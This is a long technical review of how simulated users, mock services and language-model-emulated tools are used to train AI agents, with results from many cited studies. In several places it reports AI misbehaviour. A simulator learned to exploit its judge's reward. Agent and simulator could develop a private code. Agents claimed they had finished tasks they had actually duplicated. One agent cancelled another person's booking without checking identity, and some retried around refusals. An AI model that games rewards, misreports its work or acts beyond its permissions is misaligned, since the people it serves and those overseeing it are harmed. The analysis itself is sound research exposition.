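GPT-4o is a stronger assistant than GPT-4o mini, but it did worse on the last three tests. In the quiz test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually gave one. Assistant training rewards answering questions and going along with suggestions, whereas a user has to stick to a goal. Naous and colleagues also got better results starting from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, than from a finished assistant.

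They conclude that better assistants make worse simulated users. The evidence is thin, coming mainly from one pair of GPT models and one pair of Llama models. On the User-Sim Index, which used real participants, more capable GPT models were better simulated customers. A safer conclusion is that a model that is a good assistant does not necessarily simulate users well.

UserLM-8b was also harder to help. As the assistant, GPT-4o averaged 74.6% on 65 maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Some of that drop may not come from realism, because UserLM-8b conveyed less of the necessary information (77% compared with 85%) and was far more likely to add demands that the task did not contain, such as a particular name for a function. No people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what real users would get.

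### Matching a reply or passing as human

When an agent asks Mei Davis for her order number, she might type it, say she needs to look for it, or ask why it matters. Imitation treats only the reply a person actually wrote as correct. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards for training a simulator after an initial round of imitation. A similarity reward measures how much of the real reply's content the simulated reply covers, so two of Mei's three plausible answers would score badly. A Turing reward, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human, depends on whether a judge can tell the simulated reply from the real one.

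For the Turing reward, a language model sees the user's earlier messages and both replies in random order. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply looks more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 limits an exploit seen in early experiments, where the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

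The team then asked 360 people to pick the real reply from each pair. The table shows how often they picked the simulated one by mistake, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points.

| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward helped on chatbot conversations, but on Reddit it did no better than the similarity reward. The 57% also overshoots the 50% that a perfect imitation would score, apparently because people found the simulated replies slightly more typical of the user than the user's own. The reward encourages this even with the cap, since a score of 4, which means the judge can't tell, gives a reward of 0.5, and a score of 5 gives 0.67.

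Both rewards score one reply at a time, but a simulator also has to keep the same persona throughout a conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rewarded simulated patients, students and chat partners for not contradicting their description or their own earlier statements. This reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

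### MIMESIS, from human conversations to a trained agent

Phan and colleagues combined imitation and rewards in MIMESIS, then tested whether an agent learns more from the resulting simulator. They first trained the simulator to imitate 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of human conversations, a much larger set than UserLM used.

MIMESIS then learned from ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's reply. These reports were used to train it to write a private thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. This step also repaired damage from the imitation stage, where training only on finished messages had made the model stop reasoning before it wrote. On a role-play test called Mistakes, the original 9-billion-weight model scored 60.7. The score fell to 25.7 after imitation and recovered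 only to 36.0 after reinforcement learning. Adding training on people's thoughts raised it to 63.0.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on 23 existing simulation tasks and a new one about difficult users. To design the new task, the team had GPT-5.6 search ThoughtTrace for difficult behaviour and group what it found into 13 kinds. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (41% of instances). The next most common were adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (13%) and not answering a clarifying question (11%).

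In each practice conversation, MIMESIS plays a customer with one of these behaviours, or with none in a third of cases. A language model scores four things from 0 to 1: whether the behaviour appears (*e*), whether it comes at a sensible point (*p*), whether the conversation sounds natural (*n*) and whether it fits the facts of the task (*c*). The reward is

*r* = (2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5

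The simulator receives half the reward if it announces the behaviour instead of showing it, as in "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The larger model did this in 41% of its first attempts but had largely stopped after 50 training steps. It also remained cooperative when it had no difficult behaviour to show.

Training on the 13 behaviours raised the score on a five-part version of the User-Sim Index from 73.9 to 80.2, and agents succeeded with MIMESIS about as often as with real people on τ-bench. But MIMESIS matched people's communication style on τ-bench no better than GPT-5.5 did, and in another test, a judge could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

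In the last stage, the team froze MIMESIS and used it as the simulated user to train a small agent, Qwen3-8B, in five of Qian and colleagues' UserRL environments. They trained a second agent the same way, but with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. The tests covered these five environments and three new ones, with nine simulators that neither agent had encountered in training. The table shows average scores, including a third agent's, which also received coaching.

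| User in the test | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Trained with MIMESIS and coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general-purpose models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Four specially trained simulators | 26.2 | 29.7 | 31.4 |
| All nine | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

Training with MIMESIS gave better results under all nine simulators, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Two of them, Osim and Ditto, had learned from some of the same data or tasks as MIMESIS and might therefore behave like it. Any such similarity can't explain the result, because the average gain was smaller with those two (2.9 points) than with the other seven (3.6 points).

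The gain was smallest when Claude Opus 5 played the user, but that figure is unreliable. In PersuadeGym, the user starts out agreeing with a controversial claim, and Claude Opus 5 refused to play this role in some conversations, which affected the agents' scores.

No real people took part in these tests, so they can't detect whether an agent relies on a habit that all nine simulators share. MIMESIS also differs from GPT-5.5 in realism, variety and difficulty, and the comparison doesn't show which of these helped.

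The coaching uses MIMESIS's private thoughts. After each reply from the agent, another model reads the simulated user's thought and next message and writes a note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent is given this note and rates each word of the original reply, and training favours the words it rates higher. The agent gets feedback on every reply instead of only a final score. But MIMESIS makes up the thoughts, so this feedback can train the agent to suit MIMESIS in particular.

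### The limits of a single fixed simulator

A simulator that writes convincing messages can still be a poor training partner if it nearly always reacts the same way. For example, if a simulated customer answers nearly every long list of questions, the agent learns to send such lists, even if many real customers would give up. A Turing reward would not correct this, because some real customers do answer, so each simulated reply could pass as human.

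Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, call this simulator collapse. They tried two remedies on persuasion, customer service and cooperative coding tasks. The first has the simulator write several possible replies with their probabilities and draw one at random. This improved success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% over training with a single ordinary simulator. The second trains the agent together with a population of simulators that also learn, and it improved success by up to 14%. They report a similar gain with real users.

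A developer can also add variety without changing the simulator's weights. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) describes Persona Policies, a method in which a program writes ten descriptions of how a customer might communicate. Each description is added to the simulator's usual instruction, while the task stays the same. The program starts with four traits that it can switch on or off: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A language model repeatedly edits the program, including its list of traits, in a search that favours versions that score well on two measures.

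Both measures use 19 counts from the user's messages, such as words per turn and how often the user pushes back. For human-likeness, a classifier estimates the probability that a person wrote the messages. For coverage, the program's conversations have to spread out over the range of real ones. Let *E* be the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one. If *d* is the average distance between real conversations, coverage is

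*B* = max(0, 1 − *E*/2*d*)

The classifier alone would be easy to fool, because it was trained to separate people from the default simulator and may classify any behaviour unlike the default as human, however strange. Chopra and colleagues call the resulting problem adversarial drift. Coverage counteracts it, because strange conversations are far from every real one and increase *E*. Neither measure can detect a fault that leaves the 19 counts unchanged, such as a customer who politely approves the wrong refund.

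Human raters judged simulated users with these descriptions to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the default simulators. Agents trained on the new conversations succeeded 23% more often with real people than agents trained with the default simulator.

### A supervisor that edits the training run

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, supervise another agent's training. The supervisor reads the conversations, rewards and training statistics at regular intervals. It can then change the simulated user, the rewards, the episode length or the learning algorithm's settings while the run continues. It also keeps notes for later runs.

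EAU can mix simulated users that are language models with ones that follow explicit rules, such as revealing one fact when the agent asks a question that matches it closely enough. The rules are easy for the supervisor to edit and give the same response every time, but they can't produce responses as varied as a language model's.

The largest gains came on ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function with a collaborator who knows the full specification. In the two ColBench training runs the team analysed, each kind of simulated user played this collaborator about half the time. The table shows how often a small agent, Qwen3-4B, succeeded. Except in the last two rows, training used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without EAU's full supervision. InfoPO is an earlier method that rewards the agent for gaining information.

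| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Model-played user | 20.0% |
| Rule-based user | 17.7% |
| Half of each | 21.3% |
| Supervisor with only general instructions | 20.7% |
| InfoPO | 43.9% |
| EAU | 60.0% |

Mixing the users made almost no difference by itself, nor did adding a supervisor without EAU's editing tools and rule-based user. The full combination made a large difference, but the experiment can't show which part was responsible. EAU also had up to five training runs per experiment, and the team did not match total computation across methods. On τ²-bench the gain was smaller, from 18.5% with PPO to 21.5% with EAU, and on the retail tasks EAU did worse than InfoPO. A language model played the user in these tests too.

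Judging by the log of edits, much of the supervisor's value came from finding faults. In 41% of episodes, the conversation had become stuck because a counter of the agent's questions missed some of them. When the supervisor let the rule-based user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the user gave away the reference solution. When it made the user volunteer facts more often, success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes. The second change clearly taught the agent to ask less by making the user more cooperative, and a developer who tracked only the success rate would have kept it.

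### How adversarial users go wrong

A developer can train the simulated user to find the agent's weaknesses instead of editing it by hand or with a program. The simplest reward is the agent's failure rate, but the easiest way to make an agent fail is to make the task impossible, for example by insisting on a refund that no rule allows or never giving the order number. The agent then learns nothing because it fails every attempt.

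A better reward, such as 4*s*(1 − *s*) for an agent success rate of *s*, is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. But a simulated user could earn this reward by either giving the agent everything or refusing to cooperate, with equal probability. The agent's success would then depend on luck, and training would reinforce whatever it did when the user cooperated.

Recorded facts can rule out many impossible demands. In MIMESIS's training, a customer may withhold only information they have, and an infeasible request must conflict with a written policy, so the agent has a correct answer to give. Shim and colleagues' hand-written difficult customers similarly always supply the necessary details in the end. But MIMESIS's reward enforces the facts only weakly, since a conversation that scores 0 for fitting the task and 1 on everything else still earns 0.9. Multiplying the other scores by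 the task-fit score, *c*, would reduce that to zero. As a different safeguard, EAU blocks changes that make the task harder until the agent's recent success rate reaches 80%.

If the simulated user is also rewarded for the agent's success, the two models can develop a private code. The simulated customer might learn to write "kindly" to request the cheapest item, and the agent might learn to interpret it that way. Their success rate would rise, but real customers don't know the code. Lewis and colleagues kept their simulated negotiator fixed because training both sides had moved the conversations away from human language. Training with a population of simulators makes a code less useful because it has to work with all of them, though simulators that learn together could still come to share one. Training with simulators that imitate people is a stronger safeguard. Suh and colleagues cite an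 agent for the cooking game Overcooked that practised with a model of human players and then coordinated well with real ones.

Even if it makes no impossible demands and uses no code, a simulated user trained only on rewards can drift away from how people behave. A KL penalty can keep it close to a model trained on human messages, just as it keeps an agent close to its starting policy. MIMESIS used no KL penalty during reinforcement learning and relied on its earlier training and the reward for naturalness. Persona Policies instead measures the distance to real conversations directly.

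A drawback of these anchors is that the human conversations were with older agents. If a new agent does something unfamiliar, such as asking for payment details in its first message, a realistic user may need to react in a way that appears nowhere in the data, and the anchor would discourage that reaction. A developer can reduce this problem by collecting a few new conversations between people and the current agent and using them to update the anchor as training continues.

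## What do hand-written mock services leave out?

The shop that the agent's tools connect to is usually a *mock service*, code that imitates a real one. Its developer writes the behaviour that the tasks need, such as finding and refunding an order, but tends to leave out problems that occur with real services, such as lost responses and refused requests. These omissions remain even if the simulated customer becomes more realistic.

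### How a mock service works

A program uses a service by sending requests to its *endpoints*, each of which handles one operation, such as listing orders. The code behind an endpoint checks the inputs, looks up stored data, updates it if necessary, and returns a result or an error code.

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on mocks of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. The mocks have 198 endpoints in total. Each mock keeps its data in a small database, so a program can save a copy before a task and compare it with the version afterwards. Li and colleagues note that earlier mock workplaces left out email threads, permissions that files inherit from folders, and access limits on chat channels. They checked their own mocks against responses recorded from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces.

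The table lists common gaps. Most of the habits in the last column are predictions based on how rewards work, because experiments have focused on failed calls.

| Missing from the mock | What a real service does | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Strict input checks | Rejects "$50" where it expects 5000 cents | To send amounts and dates in any format |
| Permissions | Refuses access to another customer's order | To act on any order number it receives |
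| Rate limits and timeouts | Returns an error after too many calls, or no answer at all | To search by making hundreds of calls |
| Partial failures | Stops halfway through a batch of ten updates | To resend the whole batch |
| Delays before changes appear | Takes minutes to show a new record in search results | To treat an empty search as proof that an action failed |
| Handling of duplicate requests | Returns the first result when a request repeats the same key | To resend requests without a key |
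| Other users | Sells the last item while the agent is talking | To rely on data it read twenty steps ago |
| Enforcement of business rules | Often blocks a forbidden refund | To follow only the rules that affect the reward |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps every change inside the session that made it, so that many training attempts can run at once without interfering. But this also means that nobody else ever edits the agent's data.

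### A refund that goes out twice

Suppose a customer paid $200 for an order and is owed $50 for one item. A permissive mock might handle the refund like this:

```
refund(order_id, amount):
    orders[order_id].refunded += amount
    return "success"
```

A real payment service behaves more like this:

```
refund(caller, order_id, amount, key):
    if caller may not refund this order: return error 403
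    if caller has sent too many requests: return error 429
    in one transaction:
        if key is in receipts:
            if receipts[key] is for a different request: return error 409
            return receipts[key]               # no second refund
        order = orders[order_id]
        if amount <= 0 or amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
            return error 400
        order.refunded += amount
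        save a receipt, under key if there is one
    return the receipt                         # may never arrive
```

The transaction makes all of its changes or none of them. An *idempotency key* is a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses when retrying. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a second copy of a request waits for the first to finish and then gets the same receipt.

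Now consider an agent that trained with the permissive mock:

1. It requests the $50 refund without a key, because the mock had no such input.
2. The service issues the refund, but the response gets lost and the agent sees a timeout.
3. The agent sends the request again. The order still has $150 left to refund, so the service accepts.
4. The agent tells the customer to expect $50, and the customer receives $100.

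The permissive mock would also pay twice if the agent called it twice, but it never times out, so the agent has no reason to repeat a call. Adding timeouts can make the problem worse if calls that time out never take effect in training, because retrying immediately is then always safe and looking up the order first only wastes a step.

As *RetryBench* (2026) points out, a call to a real service may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without its result being visible yet. This uncertainty makes retries hard to score. A score that only counts duplicates favours an agent that never retries, while one that only checks the final state rewards a reckless retry that happened to work.

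*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often nine recent models duplicated actions across 25,930 attempts in LIMBO, a set of six mock services with realistic faults. Repeating a refund has no further effect in LIMBO, so the duplicates were actions such as charges, emails and posts. The table shows how often the six strongest models created a duplicate.

| What went wrong | Duplicates |
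|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the response got lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the service reported a server error | 8% |
| The request timed out and took effect 90 seconds after it was sent | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

Strong models usually checked for the result of the first request before retrying. This works when the result is already visible but fails when the request is still in progress. Even the 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending all created duplicates, nearly always because the list they checked lagged behind the service and did not yet show the late action.

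When Li let every action that could create a duplicate accept an optional key, agents used one in 98% of attempts, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. Most of these models can evidently identify a key's purpose, so an agent trained on a mock without keys mainly misses practice at reusing the same key. In 90% of the attempts with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A final check that only looks for a refund would pass these attempts, but comparing the whole database would catch the second payment.

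### Rules in the prompt but not in the code

The table shows how τ-bench's public tool code divides each business's rulebook:

| Business | The code enforces | The agent has to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Returns only for delivered orders; one return or exchange per order; refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card | Checking who the customer is; getting a clear "yes" before any change |
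| Airline | Payment methods saved in the customer's profile; enough seats; payments that add up to the price | At most five passengers; at most one certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking; no changes to basic economy flights; the conditions for cancelling |

The shop's limit of one return works because the first return changes the order's status, and the code then rejects another. The airline's cancellation tool, by contrast, requires only a reservation number. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a customer called Lucas Wilson asked to cancel Olivia Gonzalez's reservation. One agent, running with a separate safety filter, still cancelled it without checking who he was.

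*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes two warnings in τ²-bench's airline rulebook that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, made wrong changes in 54 of 100 attempts at these airline tasks. In 35 of those 54 attempts, the only fault was changes that the task did not call for.

Developers can add the missing checks. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written rules into checks that run before each tool call. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), the agent tried to cancel a basic economy reservation that was more than 24 hours old and had no insurance. An added check blocked the call, the agent explained the rule to the customer, and the attempt earned full reward. Without the check, τ²-bench would have carried out the cancellation and scored the attempt 0.

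That zero is useful in training because the agent can learn the rule from it. Leaving a rule out of the code is therefore a reasonable way to teach it, provided that breaking the rule lowers the reward. τ-bench's reward does not drop when the agent skips a confirmation. The answer key can also be wrong. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known problems, including incorrect answers and contradictions with the policy. If an answer key includes a forbidden cancellation, training rewards the agent for breaking the rule.

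Enforcing every rule in code has its own risk. If blocked attempts aren't penalized, an agent can learn to try whatever the customer asks for and rely on the service to block what isn't allowed. That habit is dangerous with any real service that enforces fewer rules than the mock.

### Adding failures and changed interfaces

A developer can restore some of the missing behaviour by making calls fail on purpose. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejected tool calls at random and found that even a 10% failure rate noticeably lowered agents' performance.

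In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. Typos and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and an error on the first call by about 30. Larger models were not reliably better at handling either.

The team also trained a small model on tasks with typos, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed calls. Even so, it lost fewer points to failed calls than a model trained on clean tasks (23.1 versus 31.5). It gave up without a second call on about 240 tasks, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean tasks, and made a wrong second call on about 460, compared with 428. The training apparently made the model more persistent, but there is little sign that its second calls improved.

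*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of fault to τ²-bench and a separate tool-calling benchmark. Six faults return an error without carrying out the call, and three carry it out but return incomplete, outdated or wrong data. Scores fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points.

They then trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on retail tasks with these faults and gave it notes on which errors tend to clear up, which tools can replace others, and when to stop. On 402 new tasks with faults, the agent succeeded 20.1% of the time without training or notes. Notes alone raised this to 36.9%, training alone to 26.4%, and both together to 40.8%. On tasks without faults, success stayed at about 64%. The next table, from a single run on the same tasks, shows how the benefit depends on the share of calls with a fault.

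| Calls with a fault | Untrained, no notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.6% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 35.3% | 56.0% |
| 10% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 5% | 53.2% | 62.2% |

### Failures at the wrong rate

Published fault rates vary widely. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) suggests a mild profile with fault probabilities totalling 12% and a harsh one totalling 43%. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues used 40% in training, which they call an intentionally severe test, and acknowledge that their faults do not come from records of real incidents. At 40%, an agent would almost never practise a ten-call task without faults, because the chance of a fault-free run is 0.6%, compared with 60% at a fault rate of 5%.

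In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared different amounts of disturbance. They trained Qwen3-8B with faulty tool responses and confusing users in at most half of the attempts, and made these disturbances harder only once the model could cope with the current ones. The table shows the model's success on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Test with disturbances | Test without |
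|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No disturbances | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Disturbances in up to half of attempts | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Disturbances in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |

Adding disturbances to every training attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even on tests without disturbances. The experiment does not separate the effects of faulty tools from those of confusing users, so it can't show how much of the harm came from failed tool calls.

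Agents can also learn needless retries from high failure rates. If each call fails independently 40% of the time, at least one of three tries succeeds 94% of the time, so retrying immediately works well. Real failures tend to come in clusters. During an outage, three quick retries will probably all fail and add to the load on the service. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) recommends simulating faults that persist over time or depend on the input.

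Some simulated errors also clear up when they shouldn't. In AgentRobustBench, the first call may return an authorization error, and a correct retry then earns full credit. A real service would usually keep returning the error until someone supplied valid credentials. If a developer used this score as a reward, the agent would learn to repeat forbidden requests.

Retrying can come to dominate an agent's behavior during training. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave no reward to any attempt with four or more identical calls, but without a KL penalty, training still collapsed within 30 rounds as the repetition rate passed 80%. Training does not always increase retries, however. Chen, Cai and colleagues' agent made 13.9 tool calls per retail task with disturbances before training and 11.4 after.

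Too many permanent failures in training can teach an agent to give up too early. Suppose a temporary fault takes four retries to clear, each retry subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and the agent gets 1 for either completing a possible task or stopping on an impossible one. An agent that retries four times before stopping scores 0.80 on both kinds of fault. An agent that gives up immediately scores 1 on permanent faults and 0 on temporary ones, so its average score equals the share of faults that are permanent. If 90% are permanent in training, giving up immediately averages 0.90 and beats retrying, but if only 10% are permanent in reality, it averages 0.10. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues included impossible tasks but chose not to reward stopping, because such a reward could encourage agents to stop too soon.

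Random faults also interfere with GRPO, because an attempt that encountered no faults may score higher than the rest of its group just by luck. Chen, Cai and colleagues therefore compare attempts that encountered faults only with each other.

### The case for simple mocks

Developers use mocks to avoid several of the behaviours that mocks leave out. Wang, Lu and colleagues consider real websites unsuitable for training because logins, rate limits and changing data prevent a developer from setting up, inspecting and resetting them. A simple mock is predictable and easy to reset. It also takes little effort to write now that coding agents can do much of the work, as they did for the 94 mock web applications in CUA-Gym.

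A mock can include faults and still be predictable. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) generates its faults from a fixed seed, so a developer can replay an attempt exactly and see whether a different agent would have recovered from the same faults. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) also uses a fixed seed to generate faults, and it forbids tools from reporting a hard failure as a success.

The strongest advantage of hand-written mocks is that a developer can read and repair the code. Cai and colleagues argue that if a tool silently fails for one particular input, no change to the reward can restore the interaction the developer intended. In a short Python function, fixing the failure may take one line. The developer can also add realism only where mistakes are serious. An endpoint that looks up a shop's opening hours can stay simple, while the refund endpoint includes permissions, idempotency keys and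 occasional lost responses.

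## What happens when a language model plays the tool?

A developer can have a language model make up each response from a refund endpoint instead of writing code for it. This kind of *model-emulated tool* can answer calls that nobody planned for, whereas a hand-written endpoint can only do what its code allows. However, nothing forces the model's answers to agree with one another.

### The loop

The model that plays the tool, called the emulator here, has no database behind it. Every call goes through the same steps:

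1. The agent writes a call, such as cancel_order with an order number.
2. The training program assembles a prompt for the emulator. It contains the tool's description, the history so far, the new call and often some background, such as the task or a few example responses.
3. The emulator writes a response, which may be a confirmation, a record or an error message.
4. The program adds the response to the history, and the agent chooses its next action.

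The order's status exists only as text in that history. When the agent looks up the order again, the emulator has to find the cancellation among everything else in its prompt and write a record that reflects it.

An early use of emulators was to test agents. For ToolEmu (2023), Ruan and colleagues had a language model play the tools so that they could look for risky behaviour without connecting an agent to real ones. ZeroSearch (2025) applied the idea to training by replacing a search engine with a language model. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* that agents trained with ZeroSearch's 7-billion-parameter emulator did about as well as those trained with real search, and those trained with a 14-billion-parameter emulator did better. Search is a favourable case because a query changes nothing that the emulator would have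 to keep track of.

### Simia: one model as the office and the judge

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained agents for OfficeBench, a benchmark whose tasks can involve changing documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. In their system, Simia, OpenAI's o4-mini plays the applications. The researchers give it a list of valid actions and instruct it to reject any others. For a valid action, it writes a realistic result and marks it as a success or a failure. At the end, o4-mini reads the whole history and gives a reward of 1 or 0, under instructions not to rely on the agent's claim to have finished.

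The team first trained the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate model-written rollouts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that need one application and tested it on tasks that need two or three. They trained a second agent with reinforcement learning in the real OfficeBench software instead.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
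| Then practice in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then practice in the emulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage of emulation to its error messages. In their example, the agent tries to schedule an event at an unsuitable time. The real software returns a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator, o4-mini, returns one saying that the event overlaps with a lunch break. After receiving the emulator's message, the agent picks another time and earns the reward.

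The simulated tool's explanations may teach the agent to check the calendar before booking, which is useful anywhere, or to book first and rely on an explanation that the real software never sends. The agent did better in the real OfficeBench, with its terse messages, which favours the first reading. A developer could check this directly by counting the agent's rejected calls before and after training, or by switching to the real messages partway through.

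The explanation rests on one example, and the emulated and real environments differed in more than their messages. o4-mini also judged the emulated attempts, so the rewards may have differed from those in the real environment. The scores are consistent with test sets of 51 and 55 tasks, which would make the advantage two tasks in one set and about three in the other. The emulation also depended more on the real environment than the paper's summary suggests, because o4-mini's prompt for OfficeBench included the task's own test data. o4-mini could therefore reveal facts that the agent would have had to look up with the real tools.

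On τ²-bench, where o4-mini played both the customer and the tools, reinforcement learning added little. The average over airline and retail tasks rose from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate model-written conversations had already raised its average from 14.7% to 40.1%. This experiment had no comparison with the real environment because τ²-bench also needs a simulated customer.

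### Emulators trained for the job

Calling a large reasoning model for every tool response is expensive, so some teams train smaller emulators. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one with only 1.5 billion weights. Language models generated the training data, inventing many of the more than 20,000 tools and writing example calls and responses for them. The examples include calls with a wrong data type, a missing or extra input, or an unsuitable value, each paired with an error message.

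GTM's main benefit is speed. In a search task, each training step took 105 seconds with GTM, compared with 661 seconds with a real search service. Training raised the agent's score from 0.328 to 0.417 with GTM and to 0.424 with real search, when both versions were tested on the real service. For a tool that compiles and times code for graphics processors, the team gave GTM extra training on real results. Its predictions of whether a program would compile were then right 91% of the time, and agent training ran 11 times faster than with the real tool. After 40 steps, 5% of the agent's programs were correct and at least as fast as the standard version, compared with 8% after training with the real tool.

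GTM did worse with a document-retrieval tool unlike any in its training data. The agent's accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.34 in the first 40 steps and then collapsed, whereas training with the real tool brought it to about 0.4. An agent that used GTM for 30 steps and the real tool for the next 70 also reached about 0.4, but training was only about 15% faster during the steps with GTM. Ren and colleagues also compared GTM's tools with more than 39,000 on a public marketplace and found an overlap of just over 20%. Many of the marketplace tools with no counterpart in GTM were specific to a platform such as Slack or GitHub, and a model is unlikely to simulate those correctly.

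Recorded responses from real services should help with this. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, built an emulated environment called ToolEnv from 50,011 tool descriptions and 241,949 pairs of requests and responses. It handles each call in up to three parts:

- Rules in code check that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right form. They also inject errors such as rate limits and network failures.
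- A cache returns a stored response if there is one.
- Otherwise, a 14-billion-weight model trained on the pairs writes a response, which goes into the cache for later use.

Yue and colleagues describe the pairs as real-world data, but 10,000 (4%) come from Simia, where a language model wrote the responses. Language models also helped clean and complete the rest. Most of the pairs originated from public services, so ToolEnv has a much firmer basis than GTM. The cache saves computation, but it also preserves the emulator's mistakes because it stores invented responses alongside recorded ones.

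Reinforcement learning in ToolEnv raised a small agent's success rate on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use public web services, from 31.9% to 49.7%. The experiments compare ways of training and rewarding the agent, but they don't compare ToolEnv with live services or with an emulator trained on invented data. They therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the recorded responses.

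### Giving the same answer twice

Inconsistent responses are especially harmful when training compares several attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. For example, an agent might check whether an item is in stock in two attempts, and the emulator might answer "in stock" in the first and "sold out" in the second, so that the first succeeds and the second fails. GRPO then makes the query more probable because of the first attempt and less probable because of the second, although the agent did the same thing in both.

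Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, address this with a list of earlier calls and responses, shared across all 16 attempts at a task. The emulator's prompt includes the whole list. If a new call means the same as an earlier one, the emulator repeats the earlier response. Otherwise, it writes a new response, which the program adds to the list. The list stays short, averaging about 30 entries, because each task has its own small set of tools.

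The list also stops an agent from getting around a refusal by repeating the call, because the second try gets the same refusal as the first. Without the list, if an emulator wrongly approves a forbidden refund 10% of the time and each try is independent, an agent that makes the call five times gets the refund 41% of the time.

But the list records only the tool and its inputs, not what has changed since. In a mock service, the response depends on the stored state *s* and the call *a*:

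*o* = *f*(*s*, *a*)

The list treats a tool's response as depending only on the call, *o* = *g*(*a*), which is right only for information that never changes. If an agent looks up an order, cancels it and looks it up again, the second lookup matches the first, and the emulator may report that the order is still active. Because the attempts share one list, an order cancelled in one attempt could also appear cancelled in another where the agent never cancelled it. The emulator may detect the conflict, but the method doesn't ensure that it will. It would be safer to also record which changes the agent had made before each call, and to reuse a response only after the same changes.

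Training with these tools carried over to τ²-bench's coded ones. Qwen3-8B's success rose from 32.5% to 57.2% on retail tasks and from 8.8% to 38.2% on telecom tasks. The training also included maths and search problems, which on their own raised retail success to 38.2%. Much of the remaining gain came from hiding details that the agent had to ask the user for. Without this, retail success was only 35.3%. Lyu and colleagues say the list made training more stable, but their main experiments don't test the method without it.

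In a smaller experiment, agents trained with a 235-billion-weight emulator did no better than agents trained with a 30-billion-weight one. The team concludes that playing a tool mostly means formatting answers and matching calls. That may be true of their invented tools, where almost any plausible answer is acceptable. It is less likely to be true of a real payment service, which has particular rules that the emulator has to know.

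### One small model for everything

In April 2026, Tang and colleagues introduced TRUSTEE, in which a single free model, Qwen3-8B, supplies the whole environment. From text descriptions of up to ten tools, the model invents a task, including what the user wants and which tools the agent should need. It then plays the user and the tools, and finally judges the agent's attempt, giving a reward of 1, 0 or −1. When the average reward is high, tasks become harder, for example because users are vaguer and the judge applies more criteria.

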